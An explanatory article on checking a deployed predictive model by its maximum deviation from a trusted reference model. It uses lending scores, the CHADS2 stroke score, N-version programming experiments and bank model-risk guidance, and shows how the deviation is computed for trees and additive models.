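# Choosing a reference model for checking a deployed model

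## What a reference model is and what comparing against it measures

A predictive model takes a description of a case, such as a loan application or a patient's record, and returns a number or a category. One way to check such a model for safety is to compare it with a reference model, a second model that people already trust, and look for the cases where their outputs differ most. The reference model represents expected, safe behaviour. The results depend on which reference is chosen, because a different one changes the size of the differences and often where they occur.

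US mortgage lending offers a current example. For decades, lenders who sold loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big buyers of American mortgages, had to supply credit scores from a single model, Classic FICO, according to the Federal Housing Finance Agency. In its letter *VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (9 September 2026), Fannie Mae let every lender choose between Classic FICO and a newer score, VantageScore 4.0. The newer score uses machine learning, according to VantageScore's *New Help Is Here for Mortgage Lenders*.

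A lender thinking of switching would want to know which applicants the two models treat most differently, and averages are a poor guide to that. *Cracking the tape* (2024), by Milliman, a firm that has also assessed scores for FICO, compared the two models on 4.07 million loans. VantageScore was only 1.44% higher on average, but the correlation between the scores was 0.73, and some borrowers scored far higher under VantageScore while others scored far lower. On average, VantageScore was 2.60% higher for loans worth less than 60% of the property but 0.82% lower for loans worth more than 95% of it.

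### The maximum deviation

Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned the lender's question into an optimisation problem. The assessed model, f, is the one whose safety is in question, and the reference model, f0, is the trusted one. A deviation function, D, turns their two outputs for the same input into one non-negative number; the absolute difference is the usual choice. The certification set, C, holds the inputs over which the comparison runs. The maximum deviation is then

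max over x in C of D(f(x), f0(x)).

The comparison runs both models on every input x in C, measures the gap between their outputs, and keeps the largest gap. Both models are already trained, and the comparison does not change f to bring it closer to f0. It also ignores how common each input is, so one unusual applicant in a million can set the maximum.

For the comparison to be meaningful, D should be zero when the two models' outputs are equal and should never decrease as the outputs move apart. Wei and colleagues add that symmetry may be desirable, so that swapping the models doesn't change D. They also allow for models that sometimes abstain and pass the case to a person. D then takes a fixed intermediate value, so abstaining counts as a smaller deviation than a gross error.

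A small invented lending example makes the definition concrete. Two numbers describe each applicant: the debt ratio d, the percentage of income that goes on debt, from 0 to 60, and the yearly income i, from 0 to 100 thousand dollars. A learned model gives each applicant an approval score of

f = 0.6 − 0.01d + 0.004i.

Each extra point of debt ratio lowers the score by 0.01 and each extra thousand of income raises it by 0.004, so the scores run from 0 to 1. The reference is the simplest one possible, a constant f0 = 0.6 for everybody. Let D be the absolute difference and C the full rectangle of debt ratios and incomes.

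The difference f − f0 is then −0.01d + 0.004i. It ranges from −0.6, for an applicant with a debt ratio of 60 and no income, to +0.4, for an applicant with no debt and an income of 100. The maximum deviation is therefore 0.6, and the most deviant input is d = 60, i = 0. The models agree on some applicants. For example, when d = 20 and i = 50, the two terms cancel and both models return 0.6.

### The kinds of model involved

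The lending model f is an additive model, meaning its score is a sum of separate functions, one for each input feature. In f these functions are straight lines, but in other additive models they can bend or jump, and a fixed transformation may turn the sum into a probability.

A decision tree uses yes-or-no questions ("is the debt ratio above 50?") to sort inputs into regions called leaves, and gives every input in a leaf the same output. The constant reference is a tree with a single leaf. Researchers call small trees and additive models interpretable because people can follow how they reach their outputs.

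Tree ensembles combine the outputs of many trees, by averaging them in a random forest or adding them up in boosted trees. A person cannot take in several hundred trees at once, but an algorithm can still use the ensemble's tree structure. With a black box, an analyst can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot use the structure in between. An analyst can compute the maximum deviation more or less exactly depending on which of these types f and f0 belong to.

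### Why the inputs matter as much as the value

Solving the problem gives the maximum deviation and the input or inputs that reach it. In the lending example, the deviation of 0.6 is alarming because it is more than half the scale. The input is much less alarming, because most lenders would want a low score for somebody with heavy debts and no income. The constant reference is too crude to give one. Anyone who saw only the 0.6 could not tell this case from one in which f turned away the safest borrowers.

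Wei and colleagues give an example in which the location of the largest deviation revealed a possible fault that its size alone would not have. They compared an additive model that predicts high income with an eight-leaf decision tree. As they widened the certification set, the inputs with the largest deviation settled on capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759, where the additive model's function for capital loss drops to an oddly low value. People who report capital losses usually have high incomes, so the drop makes little sense, and the researchers flagged it as a possible artefact to investigate.

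### Scores instead of yes-or-no labels

Many deployed models end in a decision, approve or deny, but comparing decisions reveals less than comparing scores, because two decisions can only be the same or different. Suppose the lender approves every score of 0.5 or more. The constant reference then approves everybody, while f denies every applicant whose debt ratio exceeds 10 + 0.4i, which is exactly half the rectangle. The maximum deviation between decisions is 1, and half of all possible applicants tie for it, including one with a debt ratio of 11 and no income, who scored 0.49. Compared by scores, the same applicant has a deviation of 0.11 and drops far down the list.

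Thresholds also create disagreement where there is hardly any. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022), *Rashomon Capacity* (2022)

One study of how far equally good classifiers can disagree gives the example of two models that assign a case probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 for the same class. The predictions are almost identical, but a threshold of 0.5 turns them into opposite decisions. Moving the threshold can also change a single model's decisions, even though the model itself stays the same.

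We still have to choose a scale for the score. Suppose one model puts the chance of repayment at 0.98 and the other at 0.998. On the probability scale, that gap of 0.018 is much smaller than the gap between 0.5 and 0.6. Another option is log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default. On that scale, the first gap is more than five times as large as the second (about 2.3 against 0.4). A lender who cares about the difference between one default in 50 and one in 500 would prefer log-odds, and would get a different list of most deviant inputs.

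### What goes into the certification set

Wei and colleagues want C to contain every input that the model could receive, however unlikely. Their examples are a patient with a body temperature of 27°C and, for a model trained on data from men, the whole female population. They deliberately ignore likelihood because harmful outputs often come from inputs that nobody anticipated in the data. This may make their approach too cautious.

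Past records are a weak substitute for such a set. Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had bought every loan in Milliman's sample, and very few of the loans had a Classic FICO score below 620. Applicants whom lenders rejected under the old score are missing, and a lender that changes scores may start approving some of them.

With two features, C can be the whole input space. With thousands of features most of that space is nonsense, as most arrangements of pixels are not pictures of anything. C can then be a union of balls: take each known data point and include everything within a radius r of it. A radius of zero gives back the dataset, and an unlimited radius gives the whole space. Suppose the lender has one known applicant, with d = 30 and i = 50. The score is 0.5 and the deviation from the constant reference is 0.1. Now let each feature move by up to 10 in either direction, which makes the "ball"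 a square. Its worst corner is d = 40, i = 40, where the score falls to 0.36 and the deviation rises to 0.24. (Real analyses rescale the features first, so that a step in debt ratio is comparable with a step in income.)

In the mortgage experiments of Wei and colleagues, increasing the radius above zero raised the maximum deviation for additive models and for logistic regression, a simpler relative, but made no difference for decision trees and random forests. A finite test set can therefore be enough, but nobody knows beforehand whether it will be.

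Squares and rectangles also include inputs that cannot exist. In the lending example, the point of maximum deviation is one of these, since an applicant with no income has no debt ratio. This is harmless here because setting a minimum income of 1 only lowers the maximum deviation from 0.6 to 0.596, in the same corner. In other cases an impossible combination could account for most of the deviation, and an analyst has to look at the inputs to find out.

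### Labels, surrogates and written specifications

Correct labels record what happened, such as whether a borrower repaid, so they exist only for past cases. A reference model gives an output for any input, including applicants who have never had a loan. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is non-binding and does not cover generative or agentic AI, distinguishes "outcomes analysis", which compares a bank's model with real-world results, from benchmarking, which compares it with other models. Benchmarking still adds information when a model does well against labels. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) explains that models that fit the data almost equally well can assign the same person conflicting risk estimates, and that their accuracy figures don't identify who that person is.

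A surrogate model is easier to confuse with a reference, because both are often small decision trees, but only the surrogate has to match the black box. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes between learning an interpretable model from the labels and fitting one to approximate a black box. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) tests its surrogate trees for fidelity, meaning how closely they reproduce the black box. Using such a tree as f0 would be circular, because the better it imitates f, the smaller the deviation, whatever f does. For example, a faithful surrogate of a lending model that approves reckless loans would approve the same loans.

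Some tools describe how two models differ without imitating either one. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) labels sample inputs by whether two models agree, fits a decision tree to those labels, and extracts rules that describe where the models disagree. *VERBA* (2025) uses language models to describe the differences in words. Either method could help a reviewer understand a comparison, but a reviewer also needs a reason to trust the reference model, and neither method provides one.

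A written specification states requirements but may leave most inputs unaddressed. For example, a rule might require that an approval score never rise when the debt ratio rises and income stays the same. The lending model f and the constant reference both satisfy this rule everywhere, yet their scores differ by as much as 0.6. The rule also concerns pairs of applicants, whereas D compares two outputs for a single applicant. A specification can serve as a reference only after someone has extended it to give an output for every input in C.

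### What a large deviation is evidence of

A large deviation is a reason to investigate but not proof of danger, since two models can differ for good reasons. Wei and colleagues compared two models on US mortgage applications from 2018, with an eight-leaf decision tree as the reference and an additive model as the candidate to replace it. They found one large deviation that might be a problem and another that might be an improvement. The candidate's approval probability exceeded the tree's by the most for applicants with debt ratios above 52% who had requested a preapproval, a factor the candidate weighted heavily. An expert might well side with the tree and keep rejecting these applicants. The candidate's probability fell furthest below the tree's in a group of applicants who all received 0.652 from the tree. The candidate gave lower probabilities to those with low income, high debt, a low-value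 property and a loan at least as large as the property's value. Here an expert might prefer the candidate and conclude that the reference was too simple.

The same ambiguity appears when the credit scores are compared with actual defaults. Milliman found that borrowers in the same Classic FICO range defaulted less often if they had a higher VantageScore, and that the same was true with the two scores swapped. Each score contained information that the other lacked, so a wide gap between them could mean that either one had missed something.

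The FDIC (2024), another US bank regulator, gave similar advice in guidance that was in effect until April 2026. It told banks to investigate discrepancies between a model and its benchmark without assuming that the model was wrong, because the benchmark is only another prediction. It also warned against taking too much comfort from a close match. Two models trained on the same flawed records can agree on every applicant and still be wrong about some of them.

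## What makes a model fit to serve as a reference

A small maximum deviation shows that a model is safe only if some other things are also true. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The reference model f0 gives a safe output for every input in the certification set C.
2. The deviation function D tracks harm. If an output is safe, then any output within some tolerance δ of it, as D measures the distance, is safe too.
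3. The maximum deviation over C is no larger than δ.
4. Therefore the assessed model f gives a safe output for every input in C.

The conclusion follows if all three premises hold, but calculating the maximum deviation only checks whether the deviation is small. Support for the other two has to come from people who know how the reference behaves and what harm a wrong output would do.

Wei and colleagues list three kinds of model that people might have reason to trust: established models from the field in question, interpretable models that experts have validated, and models with a long record of testing and use. Trust in the first two kinds comes mainly from understanding the model, but a good record can justify trust in a model that nobody fully understands.

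### Established domain models

Credit scores such as Classic FICO are established domain models, and so are the point scores that doctors use to estimate risk. Thousands of practitioners have worked with them for decades and know how they behave.

A medical point score is an additive model with small whole numbers, so a doctor can work it out without a computer. CHADS2, for example, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. Gage, Waterman and colleagues (2001) created it by combining two older schemes, as described in *Validation of clinical classification schemes for predicting stroke*. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke"). The researchers counted strokes among 1,733 patients on Medicare,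 the US public insurance for older people, who had no prescription for the blood thinner warfarin when they left hospital.

| CHADS2 score | Strokes per 100 patient-years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 1.2–3.0 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.0–3.8 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.1–5.1 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 4.6–7.3 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 6.3–11.1 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 8.2–17.5 |
| 6 | 18.2 | 10.5–27.4 |

A 78-year-old with high blood pressure and diabetes, but no heart failure or earlier stroke, scores 3, with one point each for age, high blood pressure and diabetes. That score corresponds to 5.9 strokes per 100 patient-years, or roughly a 6% risk over a year. If a hospital's new machine-learning model puts the same patient's risk at 12%, the deviation is about 6 percentage points. A cardiologist can start investigating at once because the reference uses only five facts. Either the new model uses something else in the patient's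 record or it weighs those five facts differently.

CHADS2 is so simple that it gives some patients with different risk factors the same score. A patient whose only risk factor is an earlier stroke scores 2, and so does a patient with high blood pressure and diabetes. A better model might well separate them, and its deviation from CHADS2 would then be justified.

The rates in the table are also uncertain, because Gage and colleagues observed only 94 strokes across seven scores. At a score of 6, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10.5 to 27.4, so a deviation of five points there means little. The score ranked patients well, with a c statistic of 0.82, compared with 0.68 and 0.74 for the older schemes (0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking). But D compares predicted rates, and a model can rank patients correctly while getting all their rates wrong.

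### Models that experts have vetted

Where no established model exists, experts can vet a new one, provided they can read it. *Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles* (Dhurandhar et al., 2018) describes work with a plant that etches metal on wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into chips. Measuring the etched metal directly required slow, expensive tools, so the plant wanted a model to predict whether each wafer would fall below, within or above specification. The model could use 5,104 measurements per wafer, including acid concentrations, gas pressures and the time since the last cleaning.

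In a case described in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a neural network classified 91.2% of the most recent wafers correctly and an ordinary decision tree 74.3%. The engineer still preferred a tree because trees were more familiar, so the researchers retrained the tree on the same records, giving more weight to wafers for which several layers of the network already pointed confidently to the correct answer. This raised the tree's accuracy to 87.3%. They then told the engineer that the most important features were certain pressures, the time since the last cleaning and certain acid concentrations. According to the paper, the engineer began to control some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%.

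According to Wei and colleagues, engineers in this industry let a tree make automated predictions only if the features it highlights make sense for the process. Acid concentration would pass, since acid can eat away metal. A tree that split on the wafer's serial number would fail, even if it were accurate.

A tree that uses sensible features can still have the wrong cut-off for a measurement, or give a bad output in a leaf that few wafers reach. To catch such faults, an engineer has to follow every path to its leaf, which is practical with eight leaves but hardly with eight hundred. The etching tree would also have a weakness as a reference for the neural network, because the network had determined how much each wafer counted in the tree's training. Some of the network's errors could therefore have carried over to the tree.

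The mortgage study by Wei and colleagues shows how much the vetting matters. They asked readers to suppose that experts had found the eight-leaf reference tree sensible and safe. The tree first splits applications by debt ratio, as any lender would expect. But it also splits them by which automated underwriting system evaluated the application, with possible values that include "other" and "not applicable". A real expert might object to this split because it reflects the lender's procedure, not the borrower's finances. The tree was also slightly less accurate than the model it was meant to check, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on approved and on denied applications) of 70.9% against about 72%. The lower accuracy does not disqualify the tree, because a reference needs to be predictable and free of gross errors more than it needs to be the best model available.

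### Where the argument can fail

A reference can be safe for some inputs and untested on others. Gage and colleagues tested CHADS2 on people aged 65 to 95. CHADS2 also returns a score for a 45-year-old, but their study gives no reason to trust that score, so a certification set that includes patients under 65 needs another reference or further evidence.

The two models must also predict the same thing. CHADS2 was tested on patients who were not taking warfarin. A model trained on today's records could learn from many high-risk patients who take drugs to prevent strokes, and would then predict lower stroke rates for such patients. Its predictions would differ from those of CHADS2 partly because of the drugs. If doctors withheld the drugs because of these low predictions, patients could have strokes that the drugs would have prevented.

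A reference can also be safe only because it is always cautious. Suppose a lender's reference gives every applicant a score of 0, so that it never approves a bad loan. A new model that rejects everybody would pass with a maximum deviation of zero. The earlier lending model, f = 0.6 − 0.01d + 0.004i, would deviate most, by 1, on the applicant with no debt and the highest income, whom the lender should approve. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the software researchers Knight and Leveson similarly wrote that if producing no result counted as satisfactory, anyone could make a program "arbitrarily reliable" by having it abort every time. To rule out such references, a lender has to count wrongful refusals as harm.

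Small deviations can do harm too, if they cross a decision threshold. UC San Diego Health's *Stroke Risk Assessment (CHADS2, CHA2DS2-VASc)* recommends anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots, for a score of 2 or more. A clinic might apply this rule to predicted stroke rates and treat anyone at 4.0 or above. If the reference predicts 4.0 for a patient and the assessed model predicts 2.8, the gap is only 1.2, but a clinic using the assessed model would leave the patient untreated. If the reference predicts 18.2 for another patient and the assessed model predicts 12.5, the gap is almost five times as large, but the clinic would treat the patient using either model.

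The clinic could fix this by adding a penalty to D, say 20 points, whenever the two outputs fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The first patient's deviation would become 21.2 and the second's would stay at 5.7. D would still be zero when the outputs are equal and would still never decrease as they move apart.

Some harms depend on facts that neither model's output reflects. Anticoagulants can cause bleeding, so UC San Diego Health says doctors should always assess that risk too. Two patients with the same pair of stroke predictions have the same deviation, even if unnecessary treatment would be far more dangerous for one of them. Wei and colleagues suggest calculating separate maxima for subsets of C, such as age groups. A clinic could do this for patients at high risk of bleeding and set a stricter tolerance for them.

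Finally, the deviation may be small on the tested inputs and large elsewhere in C. In a well-known experiment, Knight and Leveson accepted student programs only if they passed 200 random tests. The worst accepted program then failed on 9,656 of a million further inputs. A program with that failure rate has about a one-in-seven chance of passing 200 random tests.

### Shared faults

If the assessed model and the reference make the same error on an input, their deviation is zero. The reference is unsafe on that input, so the argument's first premise is false, but the comparison does not reveal this. How often this happens depends on whether separately built models tend to fail on the same inputs.

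In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this for computer programs. Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. The expected benefit was largest if the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They compared all 241 yes-or-no outputs of each program with those of a "gold" program, which was in effect their reference model and had already been through several million test cases. They acknowledged that all 28 programs, including the gold one, might share an undetected fault, but thought this very unlikely.

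Six of the student programs never failed in a million tests, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, several students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking at the angle between them, but forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero.

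Knight and Leveson's tables also show how well one student program would have served as a reference for another. The programs failed 18,962 times in total, and about four in five of these failures happened on inputs where every other program was right. If we pick a failure at random and then pick another program at random, the chance that the other program failed on the same input is about 2%, so most references would have exposed most failures.

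Some pairs were much worse. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from the University of California, Irvine, failed on every one of them. With independent failures, the expected overlap would have been 0.3 inputs. (Two programs can fail on the same input with different wrong answers, so a comparison might still have caught some of these.)

Critics led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that a NASA-led study, whose programmers followed a process close to the one at UCLA, had also found that failures were not independent. They added that faults need not look alike to cause failures on the same input. They had limited their conclusion to the one program they studied, and they did not claim that writing several versions was useless.

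AI coding agents show the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Among the 48 programs that passed the initial tests, two or more failed together on 429 inputs, against about 115 expected. Many programs made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a given circle. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be much smaller when the points lie almost in a line.

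### References built from different knowledge

Models share faults because they have something in common, such as training data, a specification or a method. A reference built from different data or knowledge should therefore share fewer faults with the deployed model. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a modest version of this idea with twelve language models and 224 programming problems. They formed groups of three or five programs and let each group vote. Groups with programs from different models achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, compared with less than 30% for groups from a single model. Even when the programs came from different models, they failed together far more often than chance would predict.

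Some of the overlap in errors probably comes from the problem itself. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working independently still make mistakes in the same places. Changing the author or the training data doesn't remove that difficulty.

A reference model that uses a different method from the deployed model might reveal its errors. Physics-based weather models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, while AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather. As *Beyond the record* (2026) points out, the equations don't change when the weather exceeds a historical record. A heatwave hotter than any in the training data might therefore cause errors in the AI model's forecast but not in the physics-based one, and comparing the two could reveal the problem. An earlier study had concluded that AI models were structurally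 limited in forecasting unprecedented conditions.

But a reference that makes different errors is not necessarily the better model. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) compared AI models that forecast probabilities with the leading European physics-based system. The AI models missed far fewer record heat events, so a forecaster who always trusted the physics-based system when the two disagreed about an approaching heatwave would often have been wrong.

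The study also found that the ranking depended on which record of past weather the researchers treated as the truth. AI models trained on the European centre's operational data beat the physics-based system when judged against that data. When judged against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, they did not always beat it at the most extreme temperatures. They again beat it by a wide margin when judged against weather station measurements, which are closer to independent evidence.

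### Benchmarking in banks

Banks called this kind of comparison benchmarking long before Wei and colleagues proposed theirs. A presentation by U.S. Bank quotes examples of benchmarks from the guidance that US regulators issued in 2011, including credit risk models from vendors and industry consortia. For pricing securities, the regulators suggested models that are more accurate or comprehensive but take too long to run every day. Such a reference is trustworthy because it is more thorough than the assessed model, whereas a small decision tree is trustworthy because it is easier to read.

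In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The new text briefly mentions benchmarking as one way to check a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design and assumptions hold up. The regulators say that benchmarking may be more practical for some models than examining the underlying theory. They also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Banks are therefore not required to use benchmarking, and they can largely choose their own benchmarks.

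Under the new guidance, banks should also consider the combined risk from all their models, including the risk that shared assumptions, data or methods affect several models at once. If a bank's credit model and its benchmark use the same credit bureau file, an error in the file can push both outputs in the same direction. Such overlap is harder to detect when the bank buys its benchmark, because the vendor may not reveal its code, data or methods.

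### Choosing a reference to hide a fault

Wei and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately choose a reference that hides a model's faults. To make version 8 in Knight and Leveson's experiment look good, for example, someone could have compared it with version 20, which failed on all the same inputs. A developer who doesn't know where the faults are could still hide them by trying ten plausible references and reporting only the one with the smallest maximum deviation.

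Wei and colleagues propose transparent documentation as a remedy, with guarantees about where the information came from. A useful record would state who chose the reference, what data and knowledge went into it, which inputs it has been shown to handle safely, and which alternatives the developer rejected. The developer should write this record before running the comparison, since unwelcome results are easy to leave out afterwards.

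It also helps if someone other than the developer chooses the reference model. The Federal Reserve's guidance describes "effective challenge", in which experts examine a model critically. These experts need enough independence to stay objective and enough influence to get the model changed. A bank could ask them to choose the reference model as well.

Wei and colleagues also think using more than one reference may help. A fault then goes unnoticed only if every reference shares it. Version 15 in Knight and Leveson's experiment never failed, so using it as a reference alongside version 20 would have exposed all 323 failures of version 8. Extra references help less when many of them share a fault. When Ron and colleagues let their programs vote in groups of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, but the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

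References can also disagree with each other. CHA2DS2-VASc, a newer version of CHADS2, adds points for age 65 to 74, female sex and vascular disease. A 70-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure, but no other risk factors, scores 1 on the old scale and 3 on the new one. UC San Diego Health recommends anticoagulants from a score of 2 on either scale, so she would qualify for them on the new scale but not on the old one. Whatever the assessed model recommends for her will conflict with one of the scales, and a cardiologist has to decide which one to trust for patients like her.

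## Why trees and additive references allow exact answers

The certification set in the lending example holds infinitely many applicants, because debt ratio and income can take any value in their ranges, so nobody can run two models on all of them. But if each model is a decision tree or an additive model, a short calculation gives the exact maximum deviation over the whole set. Wei and colleagues worked out how to do this for two trees, for an additive model and a tree, and for two additive models.

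### Two trees

A tree gives the same output everywhere in a leaf. Where a leaf of the assessed tree overlaps a leaf of the reference tree, both outputs are constant, so the deviation is constant too. A program therefore needs only one comparison for each overlapping pair of leaves. If the assessed tree has L leaves and the reference has L0, there are at most L × L0 pairs.

Suppose the lender's reference is a tree with a single question. It gives a score of 0.2 if the debt ratio d is above 40 and 0.8 otherwise. The assessed tree has three leaves. It gives 0.9 to applicants with a debt ratio of 30 or less. Above 30, it gives 0.3 to those with an income i of 50 or less and 0.6 to everyone else. That makes six pairs of leaves, with these deviations:

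| Assessed tree | Reference: d ≤ 40 (0.8) | Reference: d > 40 (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| d ≤ 30 (0.9) | 0.1 | no overlap |
| d > 30, i ≤ 50 (0.3) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| d > 30, i > 50 (0.6) | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The maximum deviation is 0.5, and it occurs for every applicant with an income of at most 50 and a debt ratio above 30 but no higher than 40. A loan officer can read that description and decide which tree is right. The two outputs in the empty cell differ by 0.7, but no applicant has a debt ratio both below 30 and above 40, so a program that skipped the overlap check would wrongly report 0.7 as the maximum.

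The check is easy because each split in these trees tests one feature, so every leaf is a box with one interval (or one set of categories) for each feature. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) describes how to find the boxes. The program starts at the top of the tree with a box that covers the whole input space and cuts it in two at each split. This takes time proportional to the number of nodes multiplied by the number of features. Two boxes overlap if their intervals overlap on every feature. The method does not work for trees that test combinations of features, such as whether debt ratio plus income exceeds 70, because their leaves have slanted edges.

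A later method uses the same idea to decide whether two trees agree on every input, that is, whether their maximum deviation is zero. In *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) compare each path through the first tree with the paths through the second that lead to a different class. If no input can follow both paths in any of these pairs, the trees are equivalent. The running time is at most proportional to the product of the two trees' sizes, multiplied by the smaller size.

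An earlier paper, *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025), compared trees by rewriting each one as a minimal logical formula. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev proved that this can take exponential time. For one 183-node tree they constructed, the earlier method would have to list more than a billion combinations of feature values. The earlier paper did show why people need a program to compare trees, because it found many that looked different but had identical decision logic. For example, a tree that approves a loan only if two conditions both hold can test them in either order.

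### An additive model against a tree

The original lending model, f = 0.6 − 0.01d + 0.004i, has no leaves, since its score changes with every small change in debt or income. The reference tree still divides the problem up. Within one of its leaves the reference score is a constant, y0, and the deviation never decreases as f moves away from y0. The largest deviation in the leaf must therefore occur where f is either highest or lowest. That makes two problems per leaf and 2·L0 in total:

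max over C of D(f, f0) = max over the leaves of { D(highest f in the leaf, y0), D(lowest f in the leaf, y0) }.

Finding the highest and lowest f is simple because each feature adds its own amount to the score, whatever the values of the others. The program can choose the best debt ratio without looking at income, and then the best income without looking at debt. Here f is highest when debt is as low and income as high as the leaf allows, and lowest in the opposite corner. With the same one-question reference, there are four problems to solve:

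| Reference leaf | Extreme of f | Applicant | f | Reference | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d ≤ 40 | highest | d = 0, i = 100 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| d ≤ 40 | lowest | d = 40, i = 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| d > 40 | highest | d just above 40, i = 100 | just under 0.6 | 0.2 | just under 0.4 |
| d > 40 | lowest | d = 60, i = 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The maximum deviation is 0.6, at d = 40 and i = 0. The constant reference of 0.6 also gave a maximum of 0.6, but at d = 60. The point d = 40 is at the edge of a leaf. If the applicant's debt ratio rises slightly above 40, the tree's score drops to 0.2, almost exactly f's score, and the deviation nearly vanishes.

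Additive models that turn their sum into a probability are no harder to handle, because the highest sum always gives the highest probability. With a tree as the reference, the lender can compare probabilities directly.

The amount of work depends on the shape of each feature's function. The program checks only the two ends of the interval for a straight line, every step for a step function, and every category for a categorical feature. The work adds up across features instead of multiplying, so doubling the number of features only doubles it. A model with 20 features and 32 steps for each has about 10³⁰ possible combinations of steps, but only 640 steps to look up. Against a reference with eight leaves, the program solves 16 problems with at most 10,240 look-ups in total.

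The same calculation works with the roles reversed if D is symmetric. A hospital could use it to compare a new decision tree with the stroke score CHADS2, since CHADS2 adds up points and a higher total always means a higher predicted stroke rate.

### Two additive models

If both models are additive, so is the difference between them. For each feature, the program subtracts the reference's function from the assessed model's. It then solves just two problems, one for the highest difference and one for the lowest.

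For example, let the reference be f0 = 0.8 − 0.012d + 0.002i. Then

f − f0 = −0.2 + 0.002d + 0.002i.

The difference ranges from −0.2, for an applicant with no debt and no income, to +0.12, for one with a debt ratio of 60 and an income of 100. The maximum deviation is therefore 0.2, where f gives 0.6 and the reference gives 0.8. Checking only each model's highest and lowest scores would miss this disagreement. Both models give their highest score, 1, to the applicant with no debt and an income of 100. Both give their lowest score to the applicant with a debt ratio of 60 and no income, where they differ by only 0.08.

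Unlike the tree comparison, this method requires D to depend only on the difference between the outputs, measured on the scale on which both models are sums. For logistic regression that scale is log-odds. Probabilities are not sums. An extra 0.4 of log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to about 0.60, but 0.98 only to about 0.987. The effect of one feature on the probability therefore depends on all the others, so the program can't treat the features separately if D compares probabilities.

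The choice of scale can change the ranking. In the earlier example of repayment chances, the gap between 0.98 and 0.998 was larger in log-odds (2.32) than the gap between 0.50 and 0.60 (0.41). A lender who approves loans above 0.55 would care more about the second gap, because the two models would make different decisions only there, but the method would still rank the first gap higher. Wei and colleagues left open whether other conditions would make comparing two additive models tractable.

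The log-odds result still limits the gap in probability. If the maximum gap in log-odds is g, the two models' probabilities for any applicant differ by at most tanh(g/4), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. A maximum of 0.41 limits the difference in probability to about 0.10. A maximum of 2.32 limits it only to about 0.52, but the actual difference can be much smaller. For example, 0.98 and 0.998 are 2.32 apart in log-odds but differ by just 0.018. So a small maximum gap in log-odds guarantees a small gap in probability, but a large one doesn't necessarily mean a large gap in probability.

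Other models are additive on other scales. The stroke rates for CHADS2 rise by a factor of about 1.45 with each point, so their logarithms rise almost linearly with the score. Comparing CHADS2 with another model on the logarithmic scale would measure the ratio of their predicted rates, so 4 against 2 would count the same as 16 against 8.

### When features interact

In many real models, the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, extra income might affect the score more for an applicant with heavy debts. The debt ratio that gives the lowest score may then depend on income, in which case the program cannot choose the two separately.

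*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies additive models in which some terms depend on several features at once. It shows that finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction is as hard in the worst case for these models as for general neural networks, even if each term involves only a small, fixed number of features. Maximum deviation is also hard to compute, because finding the highest value of a sum of two-feature terms is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly.

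One fix is to compute a bound instead of an exact answer, by letting each term choose its own values for shared features. Refaeli and colleagues illustrate this with two terms that share a yes-or-no feature. The terms are −2 and 3 if the feature is "no", and 3 and −2 if it is "yes", so the total is always 1. Minimising each term separately means using "no" for the first and "yes" for the second, which gives −4. Maximising each separately gives 6. If the reference also gave 1, the true deviation would be zero, but this method would report a bound of 5.

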